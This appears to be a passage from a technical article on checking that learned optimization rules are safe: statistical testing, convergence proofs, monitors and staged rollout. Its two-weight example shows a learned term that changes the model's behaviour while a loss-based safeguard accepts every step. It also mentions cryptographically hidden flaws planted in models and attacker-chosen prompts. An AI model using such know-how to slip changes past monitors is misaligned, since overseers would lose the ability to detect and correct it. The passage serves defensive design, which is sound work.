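Automated search creates another problem because it produces many rules, and some will pass a test by chance. Suppose a search produces 100 rules that each fail 1% of the time, and the developer tests each one 300 times. About five will have no failures, and the developer might conclude that those five are safer than the others. To avoid this mistake, the developer can either choose a rule first and then test it on new runs, or require more runs without a failure from every candidate. For 95% confidence that the upper limits on all 100 failure rates hold together, a rule would need about 760 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%.

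### Convergence to what?

The convergence proofs all concern the loss, its gradient or the distance to some solution, and they don't establish which solution the rule will reach or how the trained model will behave. The earlier two-weight model, for example, predicts xa − yb from data in which a and b are always 1. Its loss is ½(x − y)², and gradient descent with η = 0.25 approaches (2, 2) from (3, 1).

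If a learned term raises both weights by 5 at the first step and does nothing afterwards, the rule approaches (7, 7) instead. The loss depends only on x − y, so the learned term doesn't change it at any step. The sum of the learned term's squares is finite, so Martin and Furieri's theorem applies. A safeguard that checks the loss or the residual accepts every step. But on a new example with a = 1 and b = 0, the model predicts 7 instead of 2.

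Martin and Furieri's converse shows that their family contains every rule that converges fast enough, including those that converge to harmful models. Verifying that a rule belongs to the family therefore rules out divergence but does not distinguish a good rule from a bad one that also converges.

Statistical methods are more flexible here. Sambharya and Stellato's bounds work with any measure that software can evaluate, so a developer could count a run as a failure when the trained model fails a test of its behavior. The method would then give an upper bound on how often the rule produces models that fail that test. This would take hundreds of complete training runs, and a model with a flaw that the test does not measure could still count as a success. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant flaws in a model that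 no practical amount of testing will reveal.

### When there is no fixed rule to verify

All of these methods assume that the rule is fixed before the run. When an agent rewrites the optimizer during training, as in OPAL, a proof about the first version does not cover later ones. Developers can still put a fixed safeguard around whatever code the agent writes, or limit how far any update can move the weights. The code for these safeguards is short and does not change, so people can verify it before the run, which they cannot do for the rule.

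In-context learning is harder to handle because there is no separate update for a safeguard to accept or reject. A developer could test thousands of randomly drawn prompts and bound the failure rate on prompts drawn the same way. That bound would not apply to prompts chosen by an attacker. A random sample would be unlikely to include altered examples like those Anwar and colleagues used.

Disco103, a learned rule for reinforcement learning, has fixed weights but a changing memory, and the agent's behavior determines what data comes next. A test in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how the rule will perform in an environment that rewards different behavior, and the convergence theorems for a fixed loss do not apply.

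### Introducing a rule in stages

Since no single method covers a large training run, developers can combine several weaker ones and increase the stakes gradually.

The first step is to freeze the rule, including its code, the weights of any update network, the settings, and any memory carried over from earlier runs. If someone later changes one of these, the earlier test results no longer apply to the rule in use. The developer should also write down what will count as a failure before seeing any results, since it is tempting to explain away a bad run afterwards.

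The next step is to run trials with models of increasing size. For each one, the developer can train a second model with AdamW or Muon from the same starting weights and on the same data in the same order. Comparing these pairs is much more informative than comparing separate runs, because the optimizer is the only planned difference. The developer needs several pairs with different random seeds to distinguish the rule's effect from chance. Some trials should train small models for very long runs to find slow instabilities with relatively little compute.

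During the main run, software can monitor the sizes of the weights and updates as well as the training loss. These sizes can reveal slow growth before the loss changes. In the two-weight example, the loss did not reveal the learned term, but the weights jumped by 5 in one step. Regular tests of the model's behavior and its performance on held-out data can catch some of the changes that neither the loss nor the sizes show.

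If a monitor raises an alarm, the developer can return to a saved copy of the model and continue with a known optimizer. The copy has to come from before the problem began, because changing the optimizer does not undo the previous optimizer's effects on the weights. A bias that built up from the first step would be in every saved copy. The known optimizer also needs a suitable step size and time to build up its running averages. Developers should test the switch on a smaller model first, because the switch itself could disrupt training.

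The last check is on the trained model. If the developer has trained a second model for comparison, both should go through the same tests of robustness, forgetting and alignment, including tests that were not used to choose the rule. At full size there will usually be no second model, so the developer has to evaluate the new model on its own and look especially for any differences that appeared between the smaller pairs of models. A good result supports releasing that model, but it is evidence from only one full-size run of the rule.
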